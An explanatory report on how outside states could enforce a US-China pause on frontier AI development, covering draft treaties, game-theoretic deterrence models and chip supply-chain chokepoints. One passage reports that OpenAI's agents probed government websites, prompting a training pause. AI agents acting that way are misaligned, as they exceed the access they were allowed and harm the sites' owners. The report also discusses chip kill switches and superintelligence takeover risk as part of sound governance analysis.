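# Third-party enforcement of agreements to pause or limit AI development

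## What an AI pause agreement is and who could enforce it from outside

An AI pause agreement commits rival developers or states to stop or cap specified frontier AI development for a time. Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose ones, which a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build by running thousands of specialised chips for long periods. Most people who want a pause fear that those companies will create artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. Others want time to deal with mass unemployment or AI-assisted weapons. No binding pause exists as of December 2026, so claims about how outsiders would enforce one are proposals, models, or inferences from arms control and other fields.

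Stopping is hard for any single developer because the others carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect the next-closest actor to catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures from 2025, but they illustrate two ways a pause can fail: a party can cheat, or an actor that never agreed to pause can overtake those that did. Other countries could help prevent both, but the cheating could also happen on their territory.

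### What an agreement would restrain

The obvious thing to limit is the training run, the long computation that sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds). Engineers measure a run's size in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A compute limit caps the computing power used in one training run or held in one place. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities, which are the source of the danger, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. An inspector can at least estimate the number of operations in advance.

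A cap on training would do little if nobody knew where the chips were, so an agreement would also have to cover chip stocks. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored sites. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and sixteen of those cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in the number format the draft uses for counting, so sixteen perform up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, they need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models, but a large run would take too long to be worthwhile unless many hidden clusters worked together, which the draft also forbids.

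Research is the third thing an agreement could restrict, and the most contentious. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so a fixed cap would eventually permit the capabilities it was meant to prevent. A single invention can cause a larger drop. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, and they think checking this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Research is harder to restrict from outside, though, because a foreign supplier can refuse to ship chips but has no comparable control over ideas.

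### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether the parties are keeping to the agreement, while enforcement means imposing consequences on those that break it. People often confuse the two, and much of the optimism about pauses is only about verification.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could probably verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility, inspected by both sides, for running checks without exposing secrets. Current rules require much less and rely on developers' own reports. The United Nations cautions in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

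If inspectors report that a party has started a training run ten times over the cap, or the party announces the run itself and sends the inspectors home, verification alone will not stop the run. What happens next depends on what others are willing to do to the violator and how quickly they can do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, for which they turn to separate measures, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions. They also concede that a country with plenty of chips might manage a breakout, an advance beyond the agreed limit, before others could stop it.

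### Who counts as a third party

An outside enforcer, or third party, is an actor that is not one of the two sides in a dispute over pausing or limiting AI development, but can penalize a violator or withhold something the violator needs. Who qualifies depends on the dispute.

If two American companies agreed to a pause, the US government would be an outside party with enormous power over both. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The ban did not involve a pause agreement, but it is decent evidence that a government can stop a domestic developer when it wants to.

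In a pause between the United States and China, the two governments are the parties and other states are the outsiders. Taiwan is the clearest example, because its company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to a 2025 United Nations figure. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that chip factories need, and South Korea makes memory chips. Other outsiders host large data centres or have markets big enough that losing access to them would hurt. These states could sign the agreement and still be third parties to a dispute between the two leading powers, as Japan would be if the United States accused China of a violation. The United States could also be the outsider with influence over the accused, if China accused an American ally of hosting a secret project.

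Some outsiders might become guarantors by promising in advance to act if the agreement is broken. Others might take no part in the agreement. These non-members could supply a violator or host prohibited development, so they may just as easily be targets of enforcement as enforcers.

None of these states is neutral by default. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies of the United States, and Taiwan depends on American support for its security. They seem much more likely to cut off China after a Chinese breach than the United States after an American one, and Beijing would presumably notice this before signing. The data-centre hosts are also poorly placed to discipline American companies, because their chip deliveries can require American approval. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November 2026 the US government began to require licences for shipments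 of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

Taiwan raises a further problem, since China claims the island and would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that treated it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international inspectors through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwan's chip factories under the rules of a pause, though Taiwan would then be a supervised supplier, not an independent enforcer.

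### Two designs led by the United States and China

Both of the most detailed proposals put the two leading powers in charge, although another proposal starts from a coalition of middle powers instead.

MIRI's draft bans every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the operations. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² need no approval. For models that predate the agreement, the draft caps further training at 10²³ FLOP, because many of them are already public and cannot be recalled. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025. They wanted to leave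 a margin for better algorithms, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

The parties would have 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. After that, they would give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for approval. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day. An Executive Council above it, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, appoint the technical body's head and approve challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations). The Council's proactive decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change the thresholds alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

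Neither the United States nor China would probably sign without the double veto, but it leaves a gap in enforcement. If either one violates the agreement, it can veto any penalty that requires a Council decision. Any other penalty would have to come from the other power acting alone or from states outside the Council. Yet Scher and colleagues give those states little part in judging the two powers. The Council may admit them as members or invite them to its debates, and the nonproliferation measures, which begin with export controls on chips, focus mainly on countries that refuse to join.

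The other design, Plan A, is a short pause followed by a long cap on AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario called *AI 2040*. The group recommends the plan but does not expect governments to follow it. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. ITmedia's Japanese summary, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, gives the stages. In 2029 the two powers suspend work on new models while people go on using existing ones. By 2030 most countries belong to a consortium that governs development. The consortium holds AI to about the level of top human experts until 2035, then keeps that ceiling until 2039 while researchers learn to make AI reliably honest and safe. The limits loosen from 2040.

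Its treatment of research is almost the reverse of MIRI's, since companies would publish their methods instead of abandoning them. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if everyone can see what any AI researcher sees, outsiders, including competitors, can spot a broken rule as it happens. This would let a third party such as a middle-sized state without a large spy service judge a breach for itself. The same researcher calls such openness "a very tall order", because companies would lose immensely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead.

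The AI Futures Project's chip rules are closer to MIRI's. According to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that would let either the United States or China halt them at any time. Cruder kill switches would be used until that technology was ready. Verification and enforcement partly merge under these rules, because the country that detects a breach can also stop the computation. The AI Futures Project calls the intended standoff "mutually assured compute destruction". Other countries would receive a share of computing power in return for joining. The group forecasts that, if governments adopt the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute in 2035.

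Two objections bear directly on outside enforcement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises the idea of putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He argues that the plan treats these countries as convenient locations rather than sovereign actors, and that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt someone to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. The first point seems right, because Canada and Mongolia would physically control the chips they hosted and would have their own interests in how to use that control. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures, despite its detail on making computing visible to governments. An outsider asked to punish a breach would need to know who had decided that a breach had occurred.

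### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Neither design is under negotiation, but the United States and China have agreed on a way to talk and to warn each other. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for serious incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

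The next round was due by November. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

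Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI result was an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it on television afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Bessent also said it would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Press accounts of the summit mention no formal session of the dialogue. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit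 in Miami in December.

Restraint inside the United States is voluntary too. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *Robust Internal Control*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed government websites. It said it would resume once it was confident of additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). OpenAI decides when that condition is met, and the terms of its pause give no outsider the power to penalise it for resuming early.

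The table lists actors that could supply the missing pressure. Its entries are inferred from what each actor controls, and none of these actors has committed to enforcing a pause.

| Possible enforcer | What it controls | Whom it could restrain |
|---|---|---|
| US or Chinese government, in a pause between companies | Domestic law, licences and product releases | Developers on its own territory |
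| Taiwan | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips | Chip buyers everywhere, though the United States far less easily than China |
| The Netherlands and Japan | Equipment for chip factories | States that expand their own chip production, above all China |
| South Korea | Memory chips for AI processors | Chip designers and, through them, developers |
| Data-centre hosts such as Malaysia and Singapore | Sites, electricity and legal authority over installed chips | Foreign developers that own or rent computing power there |
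| Large markets such as the European Union | Access to customers and trade | Companies that sell there and states that depend on exports |
| A protecting power, in a dispute that involves its ally | Defence guarantees and arms supplies | An ally that hosts prohibited development |

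## How an outside penalty changes the incentive to break a pause

Two rivals can both prefer a joint pause to a race and still fail to keep one. If each would do better by advancing in secret while the other stays paused, neither has much reason to believe the other's promise. An outsider can change this by penalizing cheating. The effect depends on how large the penalty is, how likely it is and how soon it arrives.

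### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers is that states may fail to reach a bargain they both prefer to war because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. He compares such states to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without an effective sheriff, they may not manage to leave each other alone.

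People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep agreements without an outside enforcer, because anyone who is cheated can retaliate later. The threat of retaliation doesn't protect gunslingers, because a dead victim can't carry it out. An AI pause has the same problem to the extent that one side's successful breakout would leave the other unable to recover.

According to Fearon, peace can enforce itself only if the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake, are at least as large as the advantage of attacking first. That advantage is a state's chance of winning if it attacks first minus its chance if it is attacked. If the advantage is larger than the combined costs, no division of the stakes will keep both sides from attacking. For example, a state that wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 40% when it strikes second has a 30-point advantage,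 so peace needs combined costs of at least 30% of the stakes.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case had caused many wars. He thought preventive war was more common, in which a declining state attacks because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit the strength it will soon have. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traced both kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

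### What each side gains by cheating

The most useful numbers for an AI pause come from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each government either pauses or secretly advances. The payoff to a country depends on what both do:

| What happens | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | T | 3.2 |
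| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | 0.6 |

Gan derives these payoffs from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two share control equally if they both pause or both race, while a successful breakout gives the violator all of it. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero, and its probability is 10% if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 (80% of 5, minus 0.8), and mutual restraint is worth 2.5 (90% of 3, minus 0.2). Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so these figures illustrate the logic and don't estimate what Washington or Beijing wants.

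Without monitoring, each side gets a higher payoff by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this starting point. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which a rational state would rather not build superintelligence as long as its rival doesn't either. The danger of conflict may then be enough to enforce a pause. In Gan's terms, T would be lower than C. With the payoffs above, that would be true for a government that put the risk of catastrophe from its own secret breakout above 34%, instead of at 20%. Some governments might come to believe the risk is that high, but each would also need to know that the other believed it and would still believe it after a change of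 leadership. I therefore don't expect the argument to make outside enforcement unnecessary.

### How monitoring deters a breakout

Suppose inspectors watch both countries. If one breaks out, they find it at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. The finding is useful only within the response window, w, which runs from the start of the breakout until a response no longer helps. Gan sets the follower's window equal to the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader. The chance that inspectors find the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). An earlier paper, *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), used a similar deadline, a "critical time" within which inspections must detect a violation.

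After a timely finding, the other country restarts its own development, and the violator ends up in a race worth 1.0, which is 1.5 less than staying paused. If nobody had found the breakout, the violator would have gained 0.7. It therefore no longer expects to gain from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the same rule for arms control in general: a state complies if the chance of detection exceeds its gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from detection.

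Gan rewrites the condition as a minimum rate of monitoring, where ln is the natural logarithm:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

The logarithm comes to 0.383. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to detect a breakout at a rate of 0.0319 per month, so they would take 31 months on average to find one. That is slow enough that 68% of breakouts would succeed, but the violator still doesn't attempt one because the chance of losing 1.5 outweighs the chance of gaining 0.7.

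A government worried about its own survival might want more protection than that. Limiting an attempted breakout's chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month at the start of the pause. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times m, the number of findings per month. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings per month. That is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but at the start of the pause it would catch only about half of breakouts in time, rather than 90%.

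A pause can work when the condition holds, but both countries may still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

### Why the time to respond runs out

At 0.0556 findings per month, monitoring deters a breakout only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's actual window is longer than this at the start of the pause, at 12 months, but the margin shrinks over time.

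The catch-up time shrinks because the countries stop improving their models while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so a follower that breaks out in month 24 has four times the research capacity it had at the start. Diffusion doesn't speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three quarters, from 12 months at the start to 8.61 at month 12 and 5.74 at month 24. Once it falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than cooperation is worth, and at least one country would refuse to pay for it.

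The gap between the two countries' best models hasn't changed, so someone comparing them would notice nothing. A paused rival's chip stock is therefore a better warning sign than its published models.

The date is sensitive to the assumptions. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only to month 10.9. Gan's assumption of a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth each year, may itself be too fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, was growing about 2.2-fold each year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a dollar buys more computing power each year, but growth slower than Gan's would let a pause last longer.

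Delays in responding have the opposite effect. If the injured country needs one month to restart, the date falls to 14.8, and if it needs two months, to 10.9. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such a delay could arise when chips enforce an agreement's rules. A country that has secretly found a way around the restrictions can begin at once, while its rival still has to disable them on its own chips.

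Countries that are more evenly matched have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is below the critical window from the first day. If the two are also equal in capability, a breakout puts the violator ahead immediately, and how long the pause lasts depends on how large a lead the violator needs. Gan finds that a pause between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, and can't start if it takes six.

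### Adding an outside penalty

In Gan's model, a violator's only fear is that its rival will restart. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle 1960) distinguishes this kind of response, which restores the situation that would have existed without an agreement, from military and political measures that go further. Outsiders matter mainly for the second kind. The extension below, which is not part of Gan's paper, adds outsiders to the model and keeps all the paper's illustrative values.

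Suppose that after a timely finding, an outside enforcer imposes a cost P on the violator with probability r. On average, the violator loses rP on top of the 1.5 it already loses when its rival restarts. The condition for deterrence becomes:

m ≥ ln[(T − R + rP)/(C − R + rP)] / w

With an expected penalty of 1, detection costs the violator 2.5 instead of 1.5. The required chance of detection falls from 32% to 0.7/(0.7 + 2.5), or 22%, and the critical window from 6.89 months to 4.44. Gan's paper gives month 30.6 as the last date for a nearly identical window of 4.45 months, so the penalty would extend cooperation by about a year. Other penalties give these results:

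| Expected penalty, rP | Chance of detection needed | Critical window | Cooperation lasts to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Gan's baseline) | 32% | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 5.40 months | Month 25 or 26 |
| 1 | 22% | 4.44 months | Month 30.6 |
| 2 | 17% | 3.28 months | Month 31.8, where the model stops applying |

The model stops applying at month 31.8 of the proposed 36-month pause because a breakout started after that wouldn't succeed before the scheduled restart.

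The first half-unit of penalty extends cooperation by nearly seven months, and the second by about five. Gan finds that cooperation would last to month 25.5 if the agreement also committed the follower to match the leader's safety research, and to month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much. An outside penalty of 0.5 to 1 therefore extends cooperation about as much as either of those changes.

An outside penalty also saves money on monitoring. At month 24 without a penalty, each country is left with 0.70 after the necessary monitoring, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. With an expected penalty of 1, it is left with 1.34.

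But a penalty of 1 is very large, equal to the entire value that the countries in Gan's model place on survival apart from control. Suppose outsiders punished a violator by weakening it in the race that followed, for instance by denying it chips. To impose a penalty of 1, they would have to cut its expected share of control from a half to about one twelfth. Cutting the share to zero would be a penalty of only 1.2, and the outsiders would still have to be more than 80% likely to act for the expected penalty to reach 1. A heavier penalty would have to take away something else the country valued, such as its trade or security. I think 0.5 is more plausible for a determined coalition, but the payoffs are so arbitrary that this is little better than a guess.

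The calculation also assumes that the same penalty applies to both countries, or at least to whichever is harder to deter. In practice it might apply mainly to China, since the most likely enforcers are US allies. Gan's main example assumes that the follower, whether China or another country, always has at least 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. In that case, a penalty on the follower alone is enough to extend the pause. Gan also considers a version in which the follower's time to respond shrinks as well, because the leader's compute keeps growing too. If the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress for a decisive advantage, cooperation then ends at month 12.4, when the leader becomes tempted to break out. An outside penalty on the follower would not change that date, but the same penalty of 1 on both countries would move it to about month 21.

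### When inspectors make mistakes

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Avenhaus allows for false alarms and shows that they raise the detection rate needed for deterrence, because an innocent state may also suffer, which makes complying less valuable. Outside penalties make this problem worse. If a compliant country had a 10% chance of wrongly receiving a penalty of 1, the value of complying would fall by 0.1, and the chance of detection needed to deter it from breaking the pause would rise from 22% to 25%. A false alarm that also led the rival to restart would reduce the value of complying much more.

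Inspectors who rarely raise false alarms tend to miss more real violations, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Avenhaus finds that deciding in advance helps. If the inspector credibly announces a standard under which the state gains nothing by cheating, the state complies in equilibrium. If the inspector can decide case by case whether to check, the state sometimes cheats, because the inspector would have no reason to check a state that always complied. For the same reason, a guarantor's promise to act on a specified finding should deter more than a general threat to consider its options.

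### When the injured country would rather wait

A country that breaks the pause risks a penalty and a restart of AI development by the other country. The threat to restart may be a bluff, because by the time inspectors find a breakout, restarting means joining a race that could kill everyone. The other country might prefer to let its rival go ahead.

In Gan's main example, a party that detects a violation would restart development, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. That example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe from a race. Gan bases the rest of the paper on a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which implies an 80% risk. Racing is then worth 20% of 3, minus 0.8, or −0.2, and waiting looks better. A would-be violator can work out that the other party would wait, so it loses nothing by being detected, and no amount of monitoring deters it.

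Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and Gan calculates that the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If a race carries a lower risk of 28%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from avoiding the race that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

Third parties could make the biggest difference here because they can punish a violator without joining the race. A Dutch company could stop servicing the violator's chip-making machines, for example, or a host country could cut the power to the violator's data centre. An outsider's threat can therefore be believable when the injured country's isn't, at least if the outsider doesn't fear retaliation more than it fears the breakout.

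The penalty has to be heavier, though, because it must do all the work. If nobody restarts, the violator keeps its 3.2 and loses only the penalty. The extended model then requires:

(1 − e^(−mw)) × rP ≥ T − C

The right-hand side is 0.7. With a 12-month window and the most monitoring that both sides would fund under Gan's baseline payoffs, inspectors detect 49% of breakouts in time, so the expected penalty must be at least about 1.44. At month 12, when the window is 8.61 months, it must be at least about 1.84. Even with certain detection, it would have to be at least 0.7. These figures are only a guide to scale, because a race dangerous enough to stop a restart would also change how much monitoring each country would fund.

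An outsider might impose the expected loss of 1.44 more easily by stopping the breakout than by punishing it. If the outsider halted the project and the two countries ended up sharing control, the violator would lose half of a prize worth 4, or 1.6 after allowing for the 20% risk of catastrophe. The outsider would still need to be about 90% likely to succeed.

### When the winner takes everything

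A country that expects a breakout to give it permanent control over its rivals has little reason to worry about a recession. If that control is worth 40 instead of 4, and everything else in Gan's baseline stays the same, the chance of detection needed to deter a breakout, even with a credible restart, rises from 32% to 66%. An expected outside penalty of 1, which previously added a year to the pause, now lowers the required chance of detection only to 63%. Getting it back to 32% would take a penalty of about 22.

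No realistic sanction is large enough to deter a government that is confident of a decisive victory. If the victory were complete enough, the size of the sanction wouldn't matter, because a state with superintelligence might replace the supplies that outsiders had cut off or force them to lift the sanctions. Penalties that accumulate slowly, like lost growth, are especially weak against a government that expects to be beyond their reach in a year. Outsiders have to prevent such a government from winning, or at least make it doubt that it will.

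How close AI comes to this case is disputed, and Gan's own simulation suggests that it depends on who cheats. If the follower breaks out at the start of the pause and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the model's final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same level of capability. The breakout is therefore worth attempting only if the follower can use its temporary lead before either side reaches the milestone, perhaps for sabotage or coercion. A leader that breaks out starts ahead and does research much faster, which by this logic makes it the more dangerous violator. If the leader is the United States, it is also the violator that the likely enforcers are least inclined to confront.

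A penalty can also fail because it comes too late. If both the restart and the outside penalty had to wait for a formal decision, a delay of about two and a half months would cancel the entire advantage of an expected penalty of 1. Real decisions often take longer. If only the outsiders are slow, the violator still faces an immediate restart, so the delay removes less of that advantage.

Relying on penalties is also risky, even when they work as intended. With an expected penalty of 1, the parties could cut monitoring until only 22% of breakouts were found in time and still deter a rational violator. But a leader who broke out anyway, having misjudged the odds or not believing in the penalty, would succeed 78% of the time. It would be safer to keep the original level of monitoring and treat the penalty as additional protection, at least until the shrinking window makes that impractical.

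### Buying time instead of punishing

Outsiders can also lengthen the window by slowing the follower down. Gan estimates how much catch-up time this would add, starting from 12 months:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time added |
|---|---|
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 1.3 months |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 1.5 months |
| Knowledge spreads from the leader half as fast | 2.9 months |

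The first two represent restrictions on hardware, and the third represents better protection of algorithms. Gan doesn't estimate their costs or assess whether governments could achieve them. The third result is a problem for Plan A, because the plan's openness about research methods would probably also help the follower catch up.

The gain of 1.3 months at the start of the pause is smaller than the 2.45 months by which an expected penalty of 1 shortens the critical window, but slower growth matters more as time passes. By month 24, the follower would have twice its original research capacity instead of four times. If its compute stopped growing altogether, its catch-up time would stop falling.

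A supplier that limits deliveries from the first day of a pause doesn't have to detect or prove a violation, or make a decision in a crisis. The limits work even against a government that isn't afraid of penalties. They have to apply to the leader too, so that the follower still has enough time to respond if the leader breaks the pause.

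## Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment

AI chips are the most obvious thing for outsiders to withhold from a violator. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States carry out the hardest stages of production. Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that the few firms or states that control them can deny others access. The companies could refuse to supply a violator with finished chips or chipmaking machines, or to repair the machines it already has. Whether that would help during a pause depends on how soon the refusal took effect and how many chips the violator had already installed.

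### The supply chain, stage by stage

The table covers the AI chip supply chain in order, from the machines that print a chip's circuits to the server that holds the chip. Most of the shares come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, and some of them are based on data from 2021.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Home governments | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Nikon for older types | Netherlands, Japan | ASML makes all of the most advanced machines |
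| Other factory equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | These four and ASML hold about 70% of the whole equipment market |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | Taiwan makes 92% of leading-edge logic chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | The three make almost all of it |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% |
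| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, United States | Many companies can do this work |

Nvidia's share is probably lower now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output, which Epoch AI estimated separately.

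Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML makes the kind that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chatham House considers these machines a source of geopolitical leverage for the Netherlands. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML's first EUV sale to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), they bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running. By exposing each wafer several times, Chinese engineers can make advanced chips on DUV machines, though at a higher cost and with more defects.

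A ban on new machines would therefore take years to reduce China's output. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Refusing to service installed machines would work sooner. The same article says a factory's yield (the share of its chips that work) would deteriorate after 12 to 18 months, but it gives no source. The follower in Gan's model needs at most 12 months to catch up, so a servicing ban that began after a breakout would probably take effect too late to stop it.

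Governments have also made little use of this option. The United States bars its toolmakers from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

At the fabrication stage, TSMC could cause a shortage much sooner. Wafers take several months to make, so deliveries would fall a few months after TSMC refused new orders, or almost at once if it held back finished wafers. China's best alternative is SMIC, whose leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million, according to Epoch AI.

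High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three big suppliers are effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. A buyer refused by all three would have almost no other source of HBM except any stockpile it had built. In December 2024, just before new American controls restricted sales to China, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was still using stockpiled foreign memory in 2026. If suppliers give buyers time to stockpile, a refusal to sell HBM can take more than a year to have its full effect.

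Packaging joins the processor and memory on a thin silicon base, with connections too dense for ordinary methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of enforcement methods, finds no current alternative to TSMC for this work at a comparable scale or yield. Because packaging is one of the last steps in production, TSMC's refusal to package a violator's chips could stop deliveries within weeks, even if the violator already had the memory.

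The American government can act fastest against buyers of finished chips, because it can stop Nvidia's exports as soon as it changes the licence rules. Withholding design software is slower, since it mainly affects chips that haven't yet gone into production. Refusing to assemble servers would stop deliveries within days if every assembler joined in, but if only one refused, the buyer could find another.

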